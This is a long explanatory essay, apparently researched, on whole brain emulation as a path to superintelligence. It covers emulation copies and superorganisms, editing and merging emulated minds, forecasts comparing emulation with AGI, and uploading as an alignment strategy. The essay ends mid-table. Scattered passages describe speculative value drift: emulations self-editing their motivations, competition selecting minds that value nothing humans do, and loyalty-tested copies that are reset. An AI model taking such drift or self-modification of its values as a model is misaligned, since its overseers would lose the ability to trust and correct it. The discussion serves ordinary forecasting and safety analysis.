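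The calculation so far assumes that the copies divide the 90 years perfectly, which they wouldn't. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, but two research teams can easily make the same discovery, and making it a second time adds almost nothing. The chemist's copies would be especially likely to duplicate each other's work because they start with the same hunches. If she had always underrated a certain electrolyte, all 1,000 of them would ignore it. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, raises the same problem with copies of today's AI models. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did.

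Social life among copies could make shared blind spots worse. Hanson expects em society to be more conformist than ours, partly because most of an em's companions would be near-copies of itself, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book. In a passage quoted on Econlib, Hanson writes that clans may discourage open disagreement to stay united. That would be a poor policy for a research group, whose members need to find each other's mistakes. The laboratory would probably do better with 100 copies each of ten different chemists, though it would have to scan nine more brains.

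Coordinating a thousand copies of a chemist would also take time. The copies would misunderstand each other less than strangers do because, as Sotala notes, they attach similar meanings to the same words. But within a month each copy would know things the others didn't, and none could read progress reports from the other 999 and still have time for its own research.

We can roughly account for both duplicated work and coordination by assuming that output grows in proportion to n^λ, where n is the number of workers and λ is less than one. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about AI companies, uses values equivalent to 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 from there to 200,000. With an exponent of 0.7, our 1,000 copies would do the work of about 126 independent researchers, or 630 researcher-years a year at five times human speed.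 With 0.3, they would do the work of eight, or 40 researcher-years a year. The lower value is hard to believe for a group this size, since most laboratories with a thousand staff achieve more than a single researcher would at eight times normal speed. But these exponents are guesses about groups of different workers, and a thousand copies of one person could produce less than 630 researcher-years of work a year.

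The closest thing to evidence is a set of interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much mental labour. The researchers estimated that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, mainly because experiments would still need computing power and time to run. The sample was tiny and came from the interviewers' own networks, and all five researchers were guessing. But they know the work, and their guesses fit the chemist's case, in which waiting for tests takes up most of the remaining time.

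### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman argued in 2010 that copies of an emulated human could work together far better if they were willing to be deleted. He used the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Saved states would give a group of emulations part of its advantage. Operators would save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it worked best, perhaps mid-morning after a good night's sleep. For every short task, they would start a new copy from that moment, let it finish, and delete it, so no copy would work while tired or bored. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks of up to about an hour. Hanson, who calls these short-lived copies "spurs", puts the saving at a factor of two or three, but adds that using them sacrifices the chance to learn from the task. Some copies would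 have to keep running and learning for the group to gain knowledge.

Saved states could also make emulations easier to trust. An organisation could put copies through staged situations, inspect their software as they react, and save a snapshot of one that proves loyal. It would then run working copies from that snapshot and delete each one before experience could change its values. Because the copies want the same things, they could keep agreements without courts or contracts. For example, a clan of copies that had developed an improved version of itself could limit its numbers to keep its wages high, whereas a less united clan would copy itself until wages collapsed.

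It isn't obvious that anyone would agree to live this way. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, slightly more than thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deletion after a day's work as no worse than waking with no memory of the night before. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of death. But Shulman acknowledges that the survey asked only about a person's successor, not about copies that exist side by side. Agreeing to deletion is also easier before copying than after waking up as the copy due to be deleted.

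If willingness varies, operators could select for compliance by keeping only the lineages that don't resist, but a very compliant copy may be less likely to point out that a plan is wrong or cruel. A superorganism would also value its members' lives differently from most societies. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Individuals who care about their own survival would see that loss as a catastrophe, while a superorganism that can restore its members from storage would see it as more like heavy but repairable damage.

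Shulman's groups would be collective superintelligences whose members could coordinate very easily. But the members would share the same blind spots, and every member would have any flaw that the tests missed in the original snapshot.

### Altering the emulation

To produce a mind of higher quality, builders would have to change the emulation itself. The easiest changes would imitate things that already affect people. Shulman suggests that software could mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, and Sotala suggests editing out the neural effects of fatigue and boredom. Such changes might let someone perform as well every day as they now do on their best day, which would be useful but well short of superintelligence.

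Larger changes would add capacity. Sotala thinks extra processing power could act like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once or weigh more factors in a decision. He notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. This correlation only weakly supports adding neurons to an adult brain, because a naturally large brain develops with its extra neurons and learns to use them.

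Better evidence comes from experiments described in *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012). When surgeons redirected fibres from young animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part developed a representation of what the animals saw. Mice with an added gene for a third light-sensitive pigment learned to see colours that ordinary mice can't. Cortex can apparently learn to use inputs it didn't evolve for, so an emulated brain might learn to use an added region. But adult cortex is less adaptable, and builders might first have to restore some of its youthful ability to rewire. If they restored too much, new learning could overwrite the memories and habits that made the emulation a copy of a particular person.

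A more ambitious enhancement would add new mental faculties. Sotala discusses a "codic cortex", an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which would let a mind perceive computer code as directly as the visual cortex lets people perceive objects. Anyone who had one could see at a glance that two differently written programs do the same thing, and would be a qualitatively better programmer, not just a faster one.

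Nobody knows how to design new cognitive faculties for an emulated human. Emulation is attractive because it might copy intelligence without anyone having to explain how it works, but large improvements would require that explanation. Hanson therefore assumes that emulations allow only a limited set of tweaks. Sotala finds that most of the advantages of digital minds depend on how easy they are to modify, and expects emulations to be harder to modify than AI designed to be understood.

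Builders who lack a theory of how to enhance an emulation can still use trial and error. Shulman describes making thousands or millions of copies of an emulation, changing each one differently, testing them all, and using the best as the template for the next round. He expects most changes to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. Whether anyone could do this ethically depends on whether the copies have experiences and could refuse.

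Builders could also mistake chance for improvement. Suppose 1,000 changes all do nothing, and a copy's test score varies by chance with a standard deviation of three points. The best of the 1,000 will still score about ten points above average. Builders would have to test the winners again, for long enough to catch a gradual breakdown or a drift in character. On today's chips, testing 1,000 variants would cost about $1.3 billion for one subjective week and $70 billion for a subjective year. The price would push builders towards short tests, which are the least likely to reveal these problems.

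Changes to motivation carry a special risk because the altered emulation may see nothing to repair. Sotala gives the example of an emulation that removes its distress over friends who might die by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive. Builders could keep an unaltered copy to judge new versions, but the same copy would have to judge every version. If each version approved only its successor, a long series of small, acceptable changes could end with values that the original person would have rejected.

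### Merged minds

Sotala and Valpola consider joining several minds into one. In a human brain, 200 to 250 million fibres connect the two halves, and when surgeons cut them, each half behaves in some ways like a separate mind. Sotala and Valpola propose the reverse, adding millions of connections between two brains until they share one mind. With living brains, this would require implants far more advanced than today's. With two emulations on one computer, a link between neurons in different brains might be no different from a link between neurons in the same brain.

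Each brain represents concepts in its own way, so even with the links in place, Albert's cortex would have to learn what Bob's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expect an artificial extension of the cortex to need at least days, and more likely months or years, for this kind of learning.

A mind formed by merging two emulated people could notice things that neither person could have. For example, an economist merged with a physicist might see a useful parallel between the two fields that is visible only to someone who knows both deeply. As separate people, they wouldn't know which parts of their knowledge to explain to each other. Merging would improve the quality of thinking but perhaps reduce its quantity, since directly joined brains would probably have one stream of attention instead of two. Keeping several streams would require redesigning the software so that their activity didn't interfere.

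Merging minds might produce one that is not sane. Two people who both want to promote communism might discover after merging that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. A rival could also build a mind with a hidden flaw and offer it as a partner. Many people would refuse to merge, either to protect their secrets or because they believe the merged mind would not be them.

### What selection would favour

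Selection could change the values of a population of emulations even if nobody edited any of the minds. Sotala and Valpola point out that if a worker were a tenth of a percent better than the runner-up and willing to let employers copy him, his copies could fill every job in a profession, even if there were five million of them. They expect the most copied people to include some who care little about preserving a separate identity, because such people would agree to copying and merging that others would refuse.

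The other traits that spread would depend on who decides which emulations to copy. Employers who owned their emulations might choose the most obedient. The Econlib reply to Hanson argues that robot-like emulations would identify with their owners' interests and have little personality in the human sense. If emulations owned themselves and paid for their own hardware, selection would instead favour those who worked hardest and spent most of their earnings on making more copies. Hanson expects typical emulations to be workaholics who work about 12 hours of each subjective day.

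Shulman adds that competition could force people to accept dangerous alterations. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a clan that turned down a 5% productivity gain because it carried some risk of insanity could lose its livelihood to one that took the risk. After many rounds, the surviving minds might care about nothing that we value.

This argument assumes that nothing restrains the competition. Emulations would at first be few if they cost billions to create, and governments or owners could limit copying. Shulman doubts that one country's rules would last if another grew much faster without them. He recommends choosing the earliest emulations for character as well as skill, because their copies could make up much of the later population. He also thinks superorganisms could help. Joint teams of copies from rival groups could inspect each other's territory, and regular resets would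 erase what the inspectors had learned, so neither side would have to fear that the information would be used in an attack.

### Emulated scientists and self-improvement

Emulated scientists could also improve emulation itself. They might find ways to run a brain model with less computation, design faster chips, work out which alterations are safe, or build de novo AI that is more intelligent than they are. Better software might matter more than better chips. Sotala cites a test problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The software gains for brain models may be much smaller, because an emulation has to preserve the brain's own causal steps.

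Chalmers describes how research of this kind could lead to superintelligence. He uses "AI" for any artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse. An emulated human is AI by his definition, though others dispute this classification. He argues that AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++, because a system better than us at designing intelligent systems can design a better one than we could, and that system can then design one that is better still.

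Emulation poses a problem at the step from AI to AI+ because it isn't extendible. Chalmers concludes that emulation alone would not suffice for AI+ and would need another path to supplement it. Emulated researchers on fast hardware or in large groups could still find that path much sooner than biological humans would.

The later steps depend on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 50th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers accepts that the thesis might fail in this way, or because design ability doesn't keep rising with intelligence.

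He separates this from a "speed explosion", in which the researchers get faster but no cleverer. Suppose emulated engineers need two subjective years to double the speed of computers, and then run on the computers they have built. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In practice, physical limits would stop the series, and so would the time needed to build each new generation of chips, which doesn't shrink just because the engineers think faster.

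More recent work replaces the proportionality thesis with quantities that researchers could try to measure. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models automated research on AI software with a parameter, r, and progress accelerates only if r is greater than one. r falls as discoveries become harder to make and as researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Trammell argues that such models wrongly assume that enough researchers can make progress at any speed. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

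Trammell therefore adds the tools and methods that let researchers divide work and combine the results. If these improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, progress can still explode. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, or growth speeds up once and then stays steady. Emulated scientists would begin with a large improvement of this kind, since new copies need no training, but they would have to keep finding more. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how quickly such improvements could come, so confident predictions in either direction are premature.

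### Whether speed and copying are enough

Human history is the best argument that emulations could reach superintelligence without being altered. People with brains much like ours got from stone tools to quantum mechanics by working in large numbers over a long time and leaving records for later generations. A large population of fast copies could make similar progress far faster. Bostrom and Chalmers would describe this population differently, but here they disagree only about words. Bostrom would call it superintelligent because his definition includes speed and collective forms, while Chalmers would not call its members AI+ because he stipulates that extra speed doesn't count as extra intelligence.

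People also disagree about what unaltered minds can achieve. A chimpanzee thinking a thousand times faster would not learn algebra, and neither would a million chimpanzees. Some ideas may be out of human reach in the same way. But humans, unlike chimpanzees, can write down a chain of reasoning and build on it later, so speed can make up for some limits of the mind. The economist who wanted to merge with a physicist could study physics instead, and at a thousand times human speed, six years of study would take about two days. Speed would help less with a problem that can't be broken into parts and requires holding fifty interacting quantities in mind at once.

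If researchers had emulations, they could test whether altering one adds something that speed and numbers cannot. They could set hard problems for unaltered copies, giving some ten or a hundred times as long and putting others in groups of ten or a hundred. If scores stopped rising with more time and larger groups, but an altered copy did better in an ordinary amount of time, the improvement would have come from the alteration.

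The case for speed and copying is strongest for work that can be divided up or done in small, checkable steps. Emulations could far exceed any individual human at such work if computing became much cheaper and fresh copies replaced those that had grown inflexible. They would gain much less in fields where progress has to wait for experiments. However fast it runs, an unaltered emulation keeps the abilities of its original, so it would have to be altered to become a better kind of mind. Unaltered emulated scientists might still produce a better mind by designing de novo AI, but that superintelligence would not be an emulated human.

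## Judging whether emulation could arrive before other AI

How much emulation matters as a route to superintelligence depends on whether it arrives before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches humans across most cognitive work. If AI built from scratch could already do emulated scientists' work better and more cheaply, they would have little left to invent. Ten years ago there was a serious case that emulation would come first, but few forecasters believe that now. It is less settled how soon after AGI someone could build an emulation.

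### Hanson's case for emulation first

Hanson compared emulating a brain to moving an old program to a new computer. Programmers could watch the old program, guess how it works and write a replacement. Or they could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the program unchanged without understanding it. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he listed three technologies needed to emulate a brain: cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how every kind of brain cell processes signals. None was good enough yet, but he expected all three to be ready within roughly a century.

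Hanson thought that designing AI directly would take much longer than emulation. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a blog post defending *The Age of Em*, he estimated that at past rates of progress AI would need two to four centuries to reach human ability in a typical subfield, and longer to reach it in most subfields. On that estimate, emulation could take centuries and still arrive first. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when the first emulations arrive.

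Hanson gave a more general argument when he bet Joshua Fox, at even odds, that emulations would be the first kind of AGI to dominate. The stake was whatever $3,000 invested in a stock-market fund would be worth by then. He argued that bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have accumulated so much detail that redesigning them from scratch makes little sense. The human mind is similar, and the world economy has adapted to its details, so a technology that copies those details should beat one that requires reinventing them.

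Even if emulation came first, as Hanson expected, other AI might follow soon after. He treated three centuries of AI progress as 20 doublings of the world economy, at 15 years each. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an emulation economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months.

Some readers expected the lead to last less than a second. They imagined a million copies of a brilliant AI researcher, each running at a million times human speed. Hanson replied that this workforce would cost at least as much as a trillion ems running at human speed, so the em economy would first have to grow enormously. He added that research progress, where people have measured it, seems to rise with roughly the square root of the number of researchers.

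### The case against

An emulation needs all three of Hanson's technologies at once, whereas AI developers can use each advance as it comes. Cheaper computers help them immediately, and a better understanding of the brain might too. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers will be able to emulate parts or aspects of the brain well before the whole. If they worked out how the brain stores a new fact after hearing it once, an AI company could try the same mechanism in its next model, while the emulation project would still be missing most of the brain. Christiano made the same point in the discussion that Grace led, and thought it made emulation itself somewhat unlikely.

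This objection is stronger the more the builders have to understand about the brain. If they could copy a brain as mechanically as Hanson's emulator runs an old program, they might learn little that was useful to anyone else. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* gives reasons to doubt that they could. Reverse-engineering a brain means answering questions such as why some neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have receptors for the hormone oxytocin. If a working emulation depends on thousands of such answers, AI designers will have many of them before the emulation is finished.

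In a survey from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Of the participants from AGI conferences, 46% included whole brain emulation in their answers, but none of the highly cited AI researchers who replied did.

### What AI progress has done to both cases

Hanson's extrapolation has failed. Developers found that training large models on large amounts of data worked across many subfields at once, so they didn't have to write intelligence by hand. The forecasting group AI Futures Project reported in 2026 that AI's coding ability had improved faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. It estimated that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months. AI would not progress this way if each subfield needed centuries of work.

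Hanson's argument about inherited detail has held up better than the conclusion he drew from it. Language models acquired much of the accumulated detail of human thought from people's writing. Copying this detail did work better than reinventing it, but developers copied text rather than brains. This doesn't help Hanson in his bet with Fox, which depends on whether the winning AGI is closer to an emulation of the cell connections in a particular brain or to the general algorithms found in AI journals. Language models are clearly closer to the algorithms.

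The critics were probably right that other AI would arrive before emulation, but wrong that partial emulations would be the reason. AI has advanced without much help from them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, puts neuroscience's expected contribution to AI progress so low that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day. A major discovery about the brain could still make neuroscience more important to AI progress, especially if current AI methods stopped improving.

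### When a human emulation might arrive

Most estimates of when a human brain will first be emulated fall between the late 2040s and the 2070s, with very wide margins. Sandberg's 2014 model of the field's progress had a median date of 2059. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer to *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) was November 2073 as of October 2025, based on 173 people's forecasts. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the goal as "likely a few decades away".

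Schons gives the most detailed schedule. He thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could take three to eight years and about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

Schons calls these figures optimistic. Besides the tenfold uncertainty about cost, he says the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human emulation 20 to 50 years longer. That delay would put human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Even then, it would emulate a generic human brain rather than a particular person's.

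The mouse is an early test of this schedule. A US National Institutes of Health project launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse's brain by 2028. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a complete map to take another 10 to 15 years, which would leave little or none of the 2030s for turning it into a working emulation. Schons's date therefore requires the new scanning and tracing methods to produce the map sooner than those researchers expect.

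AI will speed up some of this work, as it already has for tracing neurons. Schons doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole project, which has dozens of steps that depend on one another and require people to handle living or preserved tissue. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, not hardware or algorithms.

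Brain recordings show how large the shortage is. According to Schons, researchers in the 1980s could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings a second. They can now sample a million cells 20 times a second, a 20,000-fold improvement in about 40 years. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would require a further 860,000-fold improvement, which would take another 55 years at the same pace. Schons hopes to avoid the problem by predicting function from structure, as the survey proposes, but he calls this speculative.

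### Money and people

Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. The 2026 memo estimates the field's funding at probably the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, as explicitly pursuing human emulation.

An extra billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times the field's annual budget, according to the memo, but it wouldn't produce 10 to 50 years of progress. Laboratories would need years to hire and train people, so according to the memo the money would probably bring almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away. It would do the most good if spent on discovering the brain's update rules, which hardly anyone is working on. Paying for a mouse connectome would be easier, but the map might lack a molecule needed for the model.

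Spending on the scale of AI investment could make emulation arrive much sooner. Such spending is unlikely before AGI, according to the memo, and investors seem to have little reason to choose emulation while language models are improving and already earn money.

### Forecasts of which comes first

Several forecasts address the order directly, although each asks something slightly different.

| Forecast | Date | Result |
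|---|---|---|
| Emulation is the first route to human-level digital intelligence (Metaculus) | October 2025 | 1% |
| Mind uploading happens before AGI (Metaculus) | November 2025 | 1% |
| Hanson wins his bet with Matthew Barnett that emulations will come before de novo AGI (Metaculus) | October 2024 | 3% |
| Digital minds are unlikely to arrive before AGI (expert survey) | February–March 2025 | 89% of respondents agree |

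The first question, also listed on Metaculus as *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, requires a functioning, lasting and sane emulated human to exist before any other digital system equals humans in most or all core cognitive abilities. If neither exists by 2060, the question resolves as ambiguous. The 1% therefore leaves out futures in which AI stalls for decades and emulation arrives in, say, 2070. Those futures are probably emulation's best chance of coming first.

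Hanson's bet with Barnett, an AI forecaster, could take a long time to settle because it depends on US employment falling to about 10%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median respondent in every group expected only a small decline in labour force participation by 2030. The median of 23 forecasts on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.'s employment to population* (2024) was 37.5%. By that estimate, the bet would still be open five years after AGI.

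The expert survey, Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), covered 67 people with backgrounds in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, so the survey doesn't directly measure when people expect emulation. Respondents thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems. Caviola and Saad caution that the 89% figure may partly reflect confidence that AGI is near. They also recruited from circles that probably take digital minds more seriously than most experts do.

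Forecasts for AGI vary much more. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power centre on the 2030s. The slowest major estimate comes from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047.

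Even 2047 is about as early as Schons's optimistic date for emulation, and well before Sandberg's and Metaculus's medians. Emulation comes first only when compared with a much more demanding milestone, the full automation of labour, for which the same researchers gave a median of 2116. That milestone requires the economy to adopt the machines after they are invented. An expensive emulation in a laboratory wouldn't meet that standard either, so 2116 is a poor date to compare with the first emulation.

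### How quickly AGI could produce an emulation

If AGI comes first, it could take over much of the research that emulation still needs. The 2026 memo estimates that a human emulation would then take about six months at best, and could easily take more than a year. The memo's calculations are rough, and it relies heavily on Zanichelli and colleagues' survey and on the AI model Claude. But it separates work that AI could speed up from physical processes that would still take time.

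| Step | Time | What takes time physically | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the update rules | 3–12 months | Growing neurons in the laboratory | Choosing experiments and simulating molecules |
| Emulating and testing a mouse | 2–4 months | Preparing and scanning its brain, and repeating this if the model fails | Tracing neurons and finding errors in the model |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing, staining and imaging the tissue | Tracing neurons and building the model |

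The steps have to happen mostly in this order. A mouse emulation can't be tested properly without at least provisional update rules, and nobody should destroy a human brain before the method works on a mouse. The times in the table for these steps add up to 7 to 20 months, so finishing in six months would require overlapping some of them.

To find the update rules, researchers would grow neurons, stimulate them in controlled ways, and examine how their molecules had changed. Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature. The memo's optimistic case uses one batch to work out the rules and another to check them, taking three to six months in total. This case assumes that simulations of molecules can replace most of the experiments. With current software, however, a simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Without good simulations, researchers would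 need three or four batches, which would take 6 to 12 months.

Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. The memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. AI could reduce the number needed by choosing more informative experiments, but it would still have to wait for the cells to grow unless it found a way to make them mature faster.

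Emulating a mouse could cause the longest delay. If the emulation behaved wrongly, the team would have to work out whether the scan, the staining or the update rules were at fault, and each new attempt would take weeks to months. Slow changes would be especially hard to check. To test whether an emulated mouse's memory fades normally over three months, researchers would need three months of observations from living mice, even if the emulation ran faster than life. A cautious team might also want to emulate a monkey before a human.

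More equipment would shorten the human scan, but the chemical preparation would still take several weeks. Scanning a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years with faster expansion microscopes that nobody has built yet, so finishing the imaging in three months would require 64,000 of them. The memo allows for roughly $10 billion of equipment, which factories could build while researchers worked on the earlier steps. Finishing the imaging in three months with the optics LICONN has used would require 3.6 million microscopes.

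A superintelligent AI might invent a better scanner. According to the memo, this is unlikely because any method would have to extract petabytes of information from 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. By its own account, though, the memo is not based on a thorough search for alternatives. This is a weak point in the estimate, since human researchers would struggle to predict what a much more intelligent AI could invent.

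Other assumptions make the estimate too short. The memo counts from the arrival of AGI but assumes the AI has superintelligent abilities, such as making neuron tracing almost free. AIs that only matched human researchers would probably take longer, even in large numbers. The schedule also ends once the scan and model are finished. Checking that an emulated human could learn, remember and stay sane would take more months, although running the emulation at five times human speed would shorten some of the tests.

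Forecasters are much less optimistic than the memo. will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus users *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened*, and as of November 2025, 76 of them put the chance at 1%. They differ from the memo partly because it estimates how quickly a determined and well-funded project could succeed, while the forecasters also had to judge whether anyone would attempt it.

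There may be little commercial reason to emulate a human brain. Metaculus users' median estimate of the cost of running the first human emulation is $7,620 per subjective hour, with a range from $138 to $381,000. According to the memo, purpose-built AI would probably do almost any intellectual work better and for far less money. That would leave customers who want a human mind for its own sake, including people hoping to live on as uploads. They would need billions of dollars and a volunteer willing to have their brain destroyed.

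## Deciding whether to pursue uploading as the safer route

Someone might also pay for an emulated human for safety reasons. Developers don't know how to ensure that a highly capable AI will pursue what people want, which researchers call the alignment problem. An accurate copy of a decent person would start with that person's values, so some researchers have proposed building emulations first and letting them deal with what comes later. Others think the attempt would add to the danger, or that emulations would arrive too late to help.

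### Why an emulated human might be safer

To align an AI built from scratch, developers would need a way to give it any chosen set of values. They would also have to describe values such as fairness and happiness precisely enough for a machine to act on them. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that a well-made emulation avoids both tasks because it would already have the values of the person whose brain was copied. Psychologists and psychiatrists could also screen it for antisocial tendencies, as they do with people.

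An emulation would also start with familiar abilities. Eth points out that seven billion people had human-level intelligence when he was writing, and none had taken over the world. He expects the brain's messy design to slow attempts to make an emulation more intelligent, which would give people more time to stop a dangerous one.

A faster copy of you would remember your friends and your promises. Unless you treated it badly, it would probably still care about them, and at least a little about you. This is about the simplest example of a powerful mind that shares a weaker one's aims. The example works less well for aims that refer to oneself, since you and your copy might both want your job. Some supporters still conclude that uploading is the only way to align an AI fully with a person. They argue that to know what someone would want in every situation, an AI would need a model of that person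 detailed enough to amount to an emulation.

Emulated researchers could then work on aligning later AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon treats emulation as a temporary stage, because emulated researchers would eventually invent AGI unless someone stopped the research for good. She tentatively concludes that passing through this stage makes a good outcome more likely.

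Her main reason is that emulated researchers would have more time. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If a country with a similar lead in AI used it to run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. They would also speed up as hardware improved. If chips doubled in speed, an AI running on them would seem twice as fast to a biological human, but no faster to an emulation whose chips had improved equally.

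At the fivefold speed that seems possible with current chips, however, a four-year lead gives 20 subjective years. If building the emulation took the first year, 15 subjective years would remain. A six-month lead would probably run out before the emulation was ready. Twenty extra years of careful work could still be valuable, but other AI might do the same work for much less.

### davidad's proposal

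In 2023, the AI safety researcher known as davidad described a plan that he thought "might work to get human uploads before 2040", given unlimited funding. He discussed it with Sandberg and with Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue. The plan's appeal was that one could run alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive.

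The plan depends on an argument that a scan could ignore most of a cell's chemistry and concentrate on its membranes and synapses. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. All other signalling must be electrical, and voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes.

The shapes of neurons alone wouldn't be enough, in davidad's view, because proteins in the membrane determine how a neuron responds. He thought there were probably dozens of importantly different kinds of protein, and that a scan would have to measure how densely each kind covers every part of the cell. Technicians might tag the proteins with successive sets of fluorescent markers, or with multicoloured markers that work like barcodes. He put the chance that these proteins would be a serious obstacle at about 70%.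 Thiergart added that glia affect how fast signals travel and how they cross synapses, and davidad put the chance that glia would be an obstacle at about 30%.

The dialogue includes a rough calculation of the equipment needed. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, and expanding the tissue 11-fold in each direction increases that to about 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope images about 10^−14 cubic metres a second, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each.

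X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, could cut the cost of imaging equipment to about $3 billion (300 beamlines at $10 million each). But X-rays can distinguish very few protein tags. The cheaper method would work only if software could predict the proteins from the shapes of cells and synapses, and researchers would need the slower microscopes to test whether it can.

Commenters on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* noticed a weakness in the argument from reaction times. Research takes much longer than a reaction, and it requires learning, which changes synapses through the slow chemistry that the argument leaves out. In reply, davidad agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories.

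One participant imagined scanning a mathematics olympiad champion just before the exam and wondered whether the copy would do as well if its synapses could not change. It might, because the champion had done most of the necessary learning in the preceding months. But a copy of a researcher with the same limitation could not master a new field.

An emulation that couldn't learn might still be useful if people could break a large problem into pieces, each small enough for a fresh copy to solve without remembering the other pieces. This is called factored cognition, and davidad was very unsure whether it works. Even if it does, and even if uploads could learn, he doubted that uploading "saves the world", which was partly why he was no longer pursuing it.

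Other commenters disagreed about the value of extra time. One thought that unenhanced alignment researchers could probably solve the problem in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Another guessed that after a century they would choose a plausible but wrong solution that killed everyone. More time helps only if researchers can recognise a wrong answer. Otherwise, running the same people faster just makes the mistake happen sooner, so the case for fast researchers is stronger for work they can test along the way.

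### Partial knowledge of the brain

AI developers could use partial knowledge of the brain to build neuromorphic AI before any emulation was ready. Bostrom thought this would be more dangerous than either emulation or de novo AI. As Eth explains it, neuromorphic AI would be messier than de novo AI, and so harder to align, without the compassion and other safeguards that an emulation inherits from a whole human brain.

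Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve that first falls as AI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply as AI approaches a complete copy of one. The curve is based on two arguments, one about messiness and one about inherited values, rather than on measurements, and nobody knows where the low point lies.

Some opponents conclude that emulation research does harm unless it succeeds completely. A half-finished project could give AI companies a better learning method without producing a trustworthy emulated human. Secrecy might not prevent this, because the project would need many specialists for many years, and they could take what they knew to other employers.

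Emulation could be the safest outcome and still be a bad goal. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if emulation comes first, 20% if de novo AI does and 30% if neuromorphic AI does.

| What happens | Emulation first | De novo AI first | Neuromorphic AI first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody promotes emulation | 0% | 90% | 10% | 21% |
| A large emulation programme | 10% | 65% | 25% | 22% |

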